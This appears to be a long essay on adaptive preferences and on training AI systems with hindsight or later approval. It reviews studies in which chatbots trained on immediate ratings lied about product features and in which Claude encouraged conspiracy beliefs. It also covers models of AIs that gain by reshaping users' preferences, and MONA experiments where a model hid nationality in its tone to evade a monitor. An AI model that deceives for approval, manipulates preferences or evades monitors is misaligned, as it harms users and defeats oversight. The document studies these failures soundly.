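For example, someone who would accept eight healthy years instead of ten years with a colostomy gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8, while someone who would give up no time gives it a value of 1.

Former patients rated life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did. Their ratings were close to the public's, even though they had lived with a colostomy themselves.

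Current patients may give higher ratings because they have experienced a colostomy or because they still have one. The study separates these explanations, which the usual comparison of patients with the public does not. If experience alone explained the higher ratings, former patients should have given similar ones, but theirs were lower. Part of the gap must therefore come from another difference between current and former patients, most obviously that current patients still have the colostomy.

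The comparison also comes closer to Elster's test than any of Sen's or Nussbaum's examples. The former patients had regained the option that illness took away, and they gave life without it a low rating. However, nobody followed the same people before and after the change, so the former patients may have thought just as badly of their colostomies while they had them.

Some evidence suggests they did. In a later study, Dylan Smith and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy or a similar operation. Those whose operation was permanent became more satisfied with their lives, but those who expected a reversal did not. Gilbert and Ebert's students had shown the same pattern with posters they could or could not exchange. Everyone in the first study whose colostomy had been reversed had necessarily had a reversible one, so their low ratings could be an accurate memory of a worse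 time.

Or their memories could be faulty, as the study's title suggests. A former patient may vividly remember the surgery and the first leaking bag but forget the months when she hardly thought about the colostomy. She also agreed to a second operation to reverse it, and people tend to think less of an option they have rejected. Patients who found the colostomy hardest to live with may also have been the keenest to have it reversed.

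Perhaps neither group is wrong. A current patient may have worked out what to eat and wear, while a former patient may imagine having a colostomy again without those routines. The two would then be rating different lives. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same patients for ratings before and after a reversal, and compare what they remember with what they said at the time.

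Knowing about a condition, without having it, may sometimes be enough to make people rate it higher. *Whose Utilities for Decision Analysis?* (Boyd and colleagues, 1990) compared how different groups rated life with a colostomy. Patients who had one rated it highly, and so did doctors who treated rectal cancer, who had presumably seen many patients cope. Healthy people gave lower ratings, as did cancer patients who had been treated with radiotherapy and had no colostomy. The doctors were not coming to terms with a colostomy of their own, though they may have wanted to think well of an operation they recommended.

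A health service can end up paying for different treatments depending on whose ratings it uses. Suppose, with invented figures, that current patients value life with a colostomy at 0.9 and former patients value it at 0.7. Over twenty years, a reversal operation is worth two healthy years by the current patients' ratings and six by the former patients'. By accepting their condition, current patients have weakened the case for curing it, much as Sen's villagers weaken their claim to food and medicine by asking for little. But their higher ratings strengthen the case for treatments that keep people with colostomies alive, because twenty more years with a colostomy count as eighteen healthy years at 0.9 and only fourteen at 0.7. So a patient could reasonably object to either set of ratings.

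### Bruckner on making the best of things

A violinist injures her hand, can no longer perform, and comes to love teaching. Her new preference formed because she could no longer perform, so it fits the usual definition of an adaptive preference. It would be odd to tell her she should keep wanting to perform.

Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences of this kind, which other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes, are fully rational and worth pursuing. People have to choose among the options they have, and there is little point in organising a life around one that is gone. Bruckner cares less about whether a preference has adapted than about whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The violinist passes this test if she can think clearly about performing and still be glad to teach.

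Bruckner admits that not all reflection is enough, because people can think hard about a muddled set of preferences and still approve of it. But requiring a thorough philosophical review would be too strict, since few ordinary preferences would survive one. He also rejects the view that someone who aims very low to avoid disappointment wastes her talents, however content she is. This is his main disagreement with Nussbaum.

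His test works well for the violinist, who knows both lives, but less well for the widows in Singur. If a widow had learned from childhood that her health was unimportant, she would probably bring that belief to her reflection.

### Barnes on disability

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to using adaptive preferences to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. Many say that they are happy and would not want a cure. Critics reply that these people have adapted to a bad situation. Barnes argues that when the question is whether disability makes people worse off, critics cannot dismiss this testimony by assuming that it does.

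Barnes makes the argument in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and develops it in *The Minority Body* (2016). The book defends the view that physical disability is a way of being different and does not by itself make a person worse off. Barnes accepts that disabled people can miss out on particular things, and that other people's treatment of them can make their lives much harder. Both are also true of gay people, and few would now say that a gay man who is glad to be gay has merely adapted to a misfortune.

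Barnes does not reject the concept of adaptive preference altogether. A woman who says she is content with a violent husband may well have one, because there are good reasons to think violence harms her that do not depend on first discounting her word. Barnes therefore requires independent evidence that a situation is harmful before concluding that adaptation has gone wrong. The fact that a person likes a life most others would not choose does not count as such evidence.

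The former patients in the colostomy study had a working bowel again and may have adapted to that, just as current patients had adapted to the bag. If having a condition makes people value it more, not having it could make them value it less, so there is no obvious reason to treat people without it as neutral judges.

Elster's test also supports some of the people Barnes defends. Some deaf adults turn down cochlear implants, devices that can provide a form of hearing, so their preference persists even when they have an alternative. This evidence is imperfect because an implant does not offer them the life of someone who has always been able to hear. Implants often work poorly in adults who were born deaf, and accepting one can strain ties with other deaf people.

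### Khader on who decides

Development workers often meet women who seem to accept bad treatment. The philosopher Serene Khader thinks these workers are often too quick to conclude that the women's preferences are adaptive. She argued in 2011 that many supposed cases do not fit Elster's account, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

A woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat may want food as much as anyone. She may eat less because she depends on his wages and fears what will happen if she takes more. In that case, a job might solve the problem, but teaching her to value herself would not address it. An outsider who sees only that she eats last can't tell whether she has stopped wanting more or has made a bargain under bad conditions.

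In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a basic level of flourishing, it formed under conditions that do not support flourishing, and the person could be persuaded to change it by examining it and living under better conditions. Khader wants an outsider who suspects such a preference to start a conversation with the woman, who may have reasons the outsider has missed.

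Khader's third condition resembles Elster's test and has a similar difficulty. Better conditions also change people, so a woman who drops her old preference after moving to a city may have adapted to the city. Khader can answer that malnutrition is bad by a standard most cultures share, which gives a reason to trust the later view over the earlier one. That answer depends on agreement about what basic flourishing includes, which is much easier to find about food than about marriage or religion.

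### Where the tests disagree

A current colostomy patient might rate her life highly. Under Elster's test, that rating is adapted if it would fall after a reversal. Bruckner would not object to the rating as long as the patient endorses it on reflection. Barnes would ask for evidence of harm that does not come from discounting what the patient says. Khader's conditions would not apply, since a person can flourish with a colostomy.

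These writers divide differently over Jayamma, the brick carrier. Nussbaum can point to the men's higher pay, and Barnes and Khader could both treat unfair wages as evidence that does not depend on Jayamma's opinion. Elster would want to know whether she would ask for equal pay once she could get it. Bruckner would object least to her situation if she has thought it over and still accepts it. A later-approval criterion is closest to his position but does not require her to think it over, so her not complaining would be enough to make the kiln's wages acceptable.

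## Training AI on ratings given after the outcome is known

Jayamma had decades at the kiln to get used to unequal pay. Someone who buys a television on a chatbot's advice can find out within a day whether it has the features she asked for, before she has had time to get used to any that are missing, so her opinion of the advice is more informative then than it was in the shop.

Hindsight feedback is a rating of an AI's answer given after the rater has seen the real or simulated outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on such ratings, and these chatbots gave much more honest advice than chatbots trained the ordinary way. Their work is the best case I know of for building later approval into an AI system.

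### How a rating on the spot rewards false advice

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually rate an answer soon after reading it. If the answer is advice, they have to predict how well it will turn out, and the advice itself affects their prediction. Training on their ratings is another example of Goodhart's law, because it rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

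The same formula gives the value of the advice before and after the outcome is known:

value = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how much the customer values it).

The foresight value uses the customer's own probabilities after talking to the chatbot, while the hindsight value uses probabilities from a model of the world that has no access to the conversation. The chatbot can still influence what she buys, but not how good that purchase looks in hindsight.

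Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. She values buying one with 8K at 1 and buying one without it at −1. If the shop's chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K and she is 95% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot admits that none has 8K, she buys nothing and both values are 0. She would therefore rate the false claim higher than the true one on the spot, but lower in hindsight.

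I made up the numbers but not the behaviour. A chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained on hindsight ratings said that none of the options had it.

### Simulating what happens next

Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow, and it would be wrong to let people act on bad advice just to collect their ratings.

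The chatbot has a full list of the features of three products, which the customer cannot see. She says what she needs, the chatbot advises her, and she buys one of the products or leaves without buying. A language model then simulates the outcome and reveals, for example, whether the television she bought has 8K. She says whether she preferred this shop's service or another's only after learning the outcome. The developers use 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice to train the chatbot towards the service that customers preferred.

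During training the customer was a language model too, so the ratings could reflect that model's biases. To check this, the researchers had 30 people compare two shops in each of ten scenarios, and in every scenario the majority preferred the same shop as the model.

To measure whether customers were better off, the researchers scored each shopping trip on what they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a product with the feature, the score is the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

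After ordinary training, one small model's simulated customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility averaged −0.71. With hindsight training, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but average utility was higher, at 0.18. Chatbots that recommended restaurants or online courses showed the same pattern.

The simulated outcomes do not have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the small model itself to simulate them, utility was still 0.12. An inaccurate simulation adds errors to the ratings, but what the chatbot tells the customer does not affect those errors, so it gains nothing by misleading her.

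The honesty also seems to have carried over to other subjects. The researchers trained a second small model only on shopping, then tested how well it avoided making things up in other tasks. Its average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with 20 people in each of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, half used the chatbot with ordinary training and half used the one with hindsight training. The researchers told each participant which feature the product had to have. Participants could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price, then decided whether to buy.

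Everyone rated the chatbot straight after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, while non-buyers got no new information. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
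| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Customers gave the two chatbots nearly the same immediate ratings, so a company could not tell from these alone which chatbot was better. On average, customers of the first chatbot would have done better to buy nothing. Their ratings fell by more than a point once they learned what they had bought, while ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot hardly changed.

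People who did better with the hindsight-trained chatbot also tended to give it higher immediate ratings. With the other chatbot, the researchers found no significant link between immediate ratings and utility. More honest advice apparently made even immediate ratings a better indicator of utility.

I would not take the tiny p-values (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility) literally. The researchers generated the chatbots' replies beforehand, so people in the same scenario with the same chatbot reacted to the same text. That makes the study more like ten comparisons than 200. The hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, which reassures me more than the p-values do.

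### Five minutes is not long enough to accept anything

This result strongly supports the tracking reading. People changed their ratings after learning a relevant fact, and the new ratings agreed better with a measure that did not depend on their opinion. Few of the studies of abortion or psychiatric admission had a measure as clean as true utility to compare approval with.

But participants in the study had hardly any chance to come to accept a wrong purchase. The researchers had fixed the requirement in advance, so a participant could not easily decide that she had never cared about 8K. Half of the participants finished in under five minutes, whereas someone who has watched the wrong television for three years might say that the picture is fine. The purchases were also imaginary and could be returned, and people sometimes grow fonder of what they can't exchange.

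The study therefore shows that information improves ratings, but not that years of living with an outcome do, because no participant lived with one. To test this, researchers could let people keep real products, make half of the purchases final, and ask everyone to rate the advice again after a month and after a year. If buyers with the wrong television rated the advice more highly over time, while still knowing it had been false, this would suggest an acceptance shift.

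Liang and colleagues also prove a result that seems to favour waiting. As the rater sees further into the future, the gap between her comparisons and those of someone who could see all of it shrinks exponentially, because distant events count for less in their model. But the proof assumes that what she values stays the same. If she adapts to whatever she bought, seeing further gives her both more information and more time to adapt, and the proof doesn't cover the effect of adapting.

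Simulation may have an advantage here that the researchers do not discuss. A rater who reads that her television lacks 8K has never owned it, so she has no attachment to it and no three-year-old decision to defend. Developers would lose this advantage if they also simulated the customer's later life and asked the simulated older customer for her opinion.

A rater also needs to know about the products she did not buy. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her only about A, and she bought it. She would later see that the racks are adjustable and have no reason to complain. The researchers' formula scores her purchase at 0.81 (770 divided by 950) because she overpaid, but she would never find that out.

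The researchers call this version partial hindsight. They also tried oracle hindsight, which gives the rater the full set of information. That is feasible for a choice among three dishwashers, but for a choice between careers, somebody would have to know how the other career would have gone. Liang and colleagues say that outcomes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

### Going back to a chatbot's advice two days later

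Developers can also train models on real users' reactions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as a kind of hindsight. If someone asks for a yes or a no and then complains about getting something else, the method recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each part of its answer had it known about the complaint. Parts that become less likely count as probable mistakes. This should work for errors that people notice at once. But a customer who wrongly believes that her new television has 8K will probably reply with thanks, so her message has the same weakness as an immediate rating.

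In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with chatbots. It asked them to rate a conversation again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

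Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell (p = 0.045), as did 20 of the 23 accuracy ratings that changed, though the overall change in accuracy ratings was not significant. If people quickly came to favor advice they had taken, one would expect ratings to rise. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed.

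This is thin evidence, however. Homework made up 69% of the conversations the extension recorded, and a related email does not prove that anyone acted on the advice. All 29 clarity ratings that changed went down, but the decline was not significant either (p = 0.068). That would make sense if the test compared people, not ratings, and only about four people had changed theirs. One participant also said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so taking part in the study may have caused some of the decline.

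*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, which recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom and followed them for two weeks. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o, and 75% of these later said they had followed its advice. For the most serious problems and recommendations, the figure was 60%, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Yet the paper reports no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

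The trial gives developers a reason not to treat people's willingness to act on advice as a sign that the advice was good. A developer who scored GPT-4o by how many people took its advice would have counted these conversations as a success, even though their average effect was zero. However, following advice is different from approving of it afterwards, and an average of zero could mean that the advice helped some people and harmed others.

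### Regret and continued belief among Claude users

The largest body of evidence on users' later reactions comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for any that might lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

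Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, often by sending a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these users regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me".

Most of the users with false beliefs had no regrets. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies with Claude's encouragement, and had ended relationships or confronted supposed plotters. Most still held their beliefs, even when they had lost money or friends as a result.

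Sharma and colleagues compared approval using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms | Higher |
| Signs that the user acted against their values | Lower |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Higher |

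The first row suggests that the problem Liang and colleagues found in a simulated shop also exists outside it, since people tended to like conversations that put their judgment at risk. The effect on training is less clear. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts to test a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and selecting the answers it scored highest did not make risky ones much more or less common.

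The second row does not prove that hindsight corrects approval, because the result follows partly from the method. Sharma and colleagues often identified actions against a user's values by the regret the user expressed. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was happy with the result would probably not have been counted, and neither would someone who regretted it a week later and never told Claude. So these figures don't measure the share of people who come to regret acting on an AI's advice. A thumbs up also applies to a whole conversation, and the study could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

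In its summary of the research, Anthropic says a core part of the challenge is the gap between how users see such conversations at the time and how they experience them afterwards. Hindsight ratings could help where the outcome is obvious, as when an ex replies angrily or blocks the sender. But there was no such gap for the users who adopted false beliefs. Liang and colleagues' shoppers changed their ratings because a reliable source told them what they had bought. A user who thinks the police are secretly watching her has no such source, and she may take any denial as further evidence of the plot. Asking her again in a month would help only if she had found out by then that she was wrong.

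## AI that can influence the person who will later judge it

The chatbots in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop could mislead a customer about a television but not change what she wanted from one, so her second rating could correct her first. An AI system that talks to someone every day for a year might change what she wants, and her judgment of its work at the end of the year would then partly reflect its influence on her.

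Even brief contact with a chatbot can change how a person judges when someone sets the chatbot up to do so. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment that tried to make people's moral judgments stricter in one condition and more lenient in another. The changes were still there 14 days later. Carroll and colleagues use a mathematical model to address the separate question of whether training for approval would give an AI system an incentive to influence its judges.

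### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Developers often train an AI system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system does. The usual methods assume that a person's preferences supply a single reward function that never changes. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person can be in different "cognitive states", each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one to another. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, moods and values.

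Each reward function can score any action, including one the AI takes while the person is in a different state. This matters in the model's main example, where an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system stops.

| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before he changes | −100 | 10 |
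| Bob after he changes | 100 | −100 |

Bob now wants the AI never to show him this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the AI always to show it to him, even when he had lost interest. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so developers have to decide which set counts. The next table adds up the scores over one, two and three steps.

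| Steps | Never show | Always show, by Bob's initial preferences | Always show, by his preferences at each step | Always show, by his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | −200 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | −300 | 100 | 300 |

If the AI never shows the content, Bob never changes, and the total is the same under all three rules.

Scoring each step as it happens still favors converting Bob, even though it seems fair to let the Bob who experiences each moment judge it. Only the first showing meets any resistance, and by the third step the score is 100 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with two sets of preferences and a permanent change. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough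 ahead will cause the change. The person's initial objection lowers the score only once, so the lasting gain eventually outweighs it.

### Scoring everything by the final preferences

The final-reward objective is a training goal that scores everything an AI did by the preferences the person has at the end. As a formula,

final-reward score = R_final(step 1) + R_final(step 2) + … + R_final(last step),

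where R_final is the person's reward function once the last step is over. The AI learns to act in whatever way makes this total highest on average. In Bob's case, it has a reason to convert him even if there is only one step. By the time he gives his opinion he is a conspiracy theorist, and he awards 100 points to something he would have scored at −100 a moment earlier.

The objective is appealing because people should judge best in hindsight, and one of Carroll and colleagues' examples supports this. Sensational headlines attract a reader at first but leave her disillusioned with the service. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose them for the clicks, while one judged by her later view will choose ordinary news. She has learned something about the headlines, much as the shoppers did about their televisions.

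This argument assumes that the AI has not influenced how her evaluations develop. Carroll and colleagues conclude that because the final-reward objective doesn't count the person's earlier evaluations, it is likely to give an AI "carte blanche" for influence, even more than scoring each step as it happens.

The timing of the verdict can matter too. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he has never pursued it, and it would make him unhappy. An AI assistant could push him into it. Under the final-reward objective, its best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. When he gives his verdict, he admires poets again and approves of a long period that he hated at the time.

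Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback somewhat resembles this objective, because each sentence of an answer can affect the rater's opinion of the whole. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission may raise the score. Carroll and colleagues admit that calling this a change of preferences stretches the idea. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar incentive in recommender systems, which can gain by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

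It is harder to show that training has produced such influence in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common in feedback on Claude between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They do not know the cause, which could include changes in the models, in which users chose to leave feedback, or in how much those users trusted AI.

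### A personal trainer with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

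Many people would side with Bob as he was before the change and with Diana as she is after it. But the two cases are identical in the model, so no formula that uses only these scores can match both judgments. Diana's later approval looks like tracking and Bob's looks like acceptance, but that difference depends on facts the scores leave out, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true and whether exercise does Diana good. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the two cases, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant for a system that deals with millions of situations. Even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

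Adding up the scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to Bob before and after his conversion. If they do, and the scores are accurate, one could argue that converting him is worth it because he gains more afterwards than he loses at first. Adding them up also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. The earlier Bob could prevent the conversion by scoring it at −10,000, the later Bob could respond by raising his own score, and neither would have a reason to stop.

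Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples is a stronger argument against adding up scores across steps. A person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influencing her would raise those scores to 25 and 20, so she prefers being left alone both before and after the change. But if each step is scored as it happens, influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25 over two steps, while leaving her alone throughout earns only 10. Over a single step, the final-reward objective also favours influencing her, by 20 to 5. The AI would gain by making her easier to please, although she never comes to prefer what it did.

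### Choosing the worse outcome without manipulating anyone

Bob's AI system influences his mind directly, but an AI could also gain approval just by choosing outcomes that people easily come to accept. In the opening section's example, outcome A is worth 6 and outcome B is worth 4. Suppose B is irreversible and has an acceptance shift of 5, while people can still get out of A, which has a shift of 2. As before, these numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study.

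| Outcome | Value | Acceptance shift | Later approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reversible | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| B, irreversible | 4 | 5 | 9 |

An AI that maximises later approval picks B. It doesn't have to lie to anyone, flatter anyone or argue for anything. It also needs no concept of acceptance. If people in its training data approved more of outcomes they could not undo, it could learn to favour such outcomes just as it learns any other pattern. In general, it picks the worse outcome whenever

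shift of B − shift of A > value of A − value of B.

Here the difference in shifts is 3 and the difference in value is 2.

Asking people how they feel would not reveal the mistake, because with shifts this large they would be glad of whichever outcome they got. Both outcomes exceed the earlier pass mark of 5, so either would count as a success under a later-approval criterion. Anyone who does discover that A would have been better can't go back.

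The least certain premise is that irreversibility would raise B's shift so far above A's. The evidence that irreversibility raises approval at all comes largely from small experiments with low stakes. If B's shift were 3.5 instead of 5, its later approval would be 7.5 and the AI would pick A. The problem is therefore most likely when two outcomes are close in value, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

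The premise is easier to believe for an AI system than for a typical laboratory choice, for two reasons. First, a system that compares thousands of plans and maximises approval will tend to select the few whose irreversible outcomes produce large shifts in approval, even if the average shift is small. Second, some real attachments are far stronger than a student's liking for a poster. In Harman's example of the mother of four, love for a fifth child was enough to outweigh a considerable loss to the whole family.

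Rules against manipulation might not help. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a standard based only on satisfying preferences cannot distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. It proposes governing how preferences change. One might check for the three harms that Sharma and colleagues looked for.

The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs above nature. Both would fail the check, and so would converting Bob if the theories are false. But a person who has lived with B for ten years may know all the facts and have formed her opinion without pressure. She could pass all three parts of the check and still have been given the worse outcome because she was going to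 approve of it.

Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition: an AI influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. This includes side effects, so choosing B counts as influence, but so does choosing A, because people also grow to like A. The definition can be used to identify both changes, but not to decide which one to avoid.

### Relying on other preferences

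If the final preferences are unreliable, developers could score everything by the person's initial preferences. That would protect Bob. It would also lead the AI to choose A over B, as long as the person could tell in advance which was better, because at that point she has not yet come to accept either.

Judging an AI by a person's initial preferences can lead to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, and he later lost interest, the AI would do best by those preferences if it drew him back in. In another example, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns because his initial preferences favour them, even though he might have come to question them. Asking him about his preferences again from time to time may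 not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he is likely to give the same answer.

An AI that acts on a person's initial preferences can also influence them harmfully. If it acted on Derek's initial ambition, it would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score his life at −10 at every step.

A second option is to use the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This allows for her changing her mind as she gets older, but excludes approval that the AI produced. Like ignoring any consent that a psychiatric treatment caused, the rule also excludes improvements. A tutor or a therapist is useful partly because they lead people to value things they otherwise wouldn't. Derek's case would also remain a problem, since he admires poets without any help from the AI. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the AI to alter the person's preferences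 at all, but in most of their examples the AI could then do nothing.

Someone also has to decide what "without the AI" means. Researchers studying the influence of social media feeds have compared them with chronological posts, random posts, other recommendation systems and no platform at all. Each comparison could give a different answer about what users would have wanted.

Developers could instead treat one standpoint as correct, such as Bob's before the change and Diana's after exercise. A more ambitious version, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004, uses what a person would want if she knew more and thought faster. If the standpoint is sound, the AI chooses well between A and B. But to choose a standpoint, developers must decide beforehand which changes in a person are good, and relying on later approval was meant to avoid that question. Nobody can interview the better-informed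 version of a person, and a social media company would need a standpoint that works for everything from hobbies to political parties. Even if developers choose the right standpoint, the person may not keep it, because the plan that best satisfies one set of preferences may leave the person with another, as happens to Derek.

### When every standpoint has to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between the different sets of preferences a person could come to have. It allows an AI to follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set. Among the plans that pass, the AI must choose one that cannot be made better according to one set without becoming worse according to another.

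The proposal extends an idea from the debate about nudges. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul evaluated a nudge by the person's own judgment after it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that this judgment could mislead if the nudge had manipulated her preferences, and suggested requiring that she judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor had taken up, but remaining stuck is the worst outcome from every standpoint. The rule allows the AI to encourage either career, but it would forbid converting Bob, because Bob as he is now objects.

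It would also forbid the trainer from nudging Diana, and a piano teacher who followed it would have to give up on a child who complains every week. In many settings, the only plan that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers in this position should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for Bob's AI, but less obviously sensible for an assistant meant for people who want help to change. Doing nothing also has consequences, since a child without piano lessons will still develop tastes as they grow up.

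Nor does the rule always prevent the AI from choosing B. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 3 by every standpoint.

| Standpoint | A | B | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either outcome | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| After living with A | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| After living with B | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Both outcomes beat doing nothing in every row. Neither beats the other in every row, because people who have lived with B prefer B, so the rule allows both. If doing nothing were worth 5, B would fail in the first row and only A would pass. The rule keeps people from ending up worse off than they would have been without the AI, but they can still get the lesser of two improvements. An AI that broke the tie by later approval would choose B.

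### Approval before anyone knows the outcome

A different approach is to collect approval before the outcome exists. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training an AI system on an overseer's opinion of each step before anyone sees where it leads. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each step,

training reward = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later.

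The AI learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, so it gains nothing by setting up later rewards. Any planning ahead has to come from the overseer, and training therefore favours only plans that make sense to a person in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

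Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for the final decision back to the rewriting step. The model trained this way learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances fairly neutrally and expressed more doubt about an otherwise identical English applicant, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

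The researchers then made approval depend on outcomes. They passed the rewritten application to a second, unchanging model and based approval on that model's decision rather than on whether the application looked good. The hidden signals came back, even though the first model was still learning only from its current step.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues about simulated hindsight. They accept that it can expose a false answer, but warn that it also rewards an AI for reaching good-looking outcomes by means the overseer doesn't understand. For future systems more capable than people, they recommend approval in advance, along with other ways to detect individual bad steps. The two studies tested different dangers, so their results do not conflict.

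An overseer who judges A and B beforehand has not had time to accept either. If she judges them accurately, she scores A at 6 and B at 4, and the AI learns to choose A. This works only if she judges which outcome is better. If she instead asks a forecaster which one people will approve of more, the correct answer is B, and the acceptance shift affects the training before anyone has experienced either outcome. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger in using a prediction market to advise the overseer. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead her to approve a trick she doesn't know about.

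They rank possible kinds of approval by how much each depends on results. In the safest kind, the overseer judges whether a step would help her finish the task herself. Approval based on simulated outcomes ranks lower, and approval based on the real result ranks lowest, because waiting for that result makes the method the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Later approval belongs with this last kind, since it requires both the result and a person who has lived with it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returns to one of the original tests, in which an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches it. The paper tries approval from a learned model and treats the choice of approval as an open problem, since the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

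An AI trained on approval given in advance will probably not learn excellent strategies that people cannot recognise as excellent beforehand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' failures.

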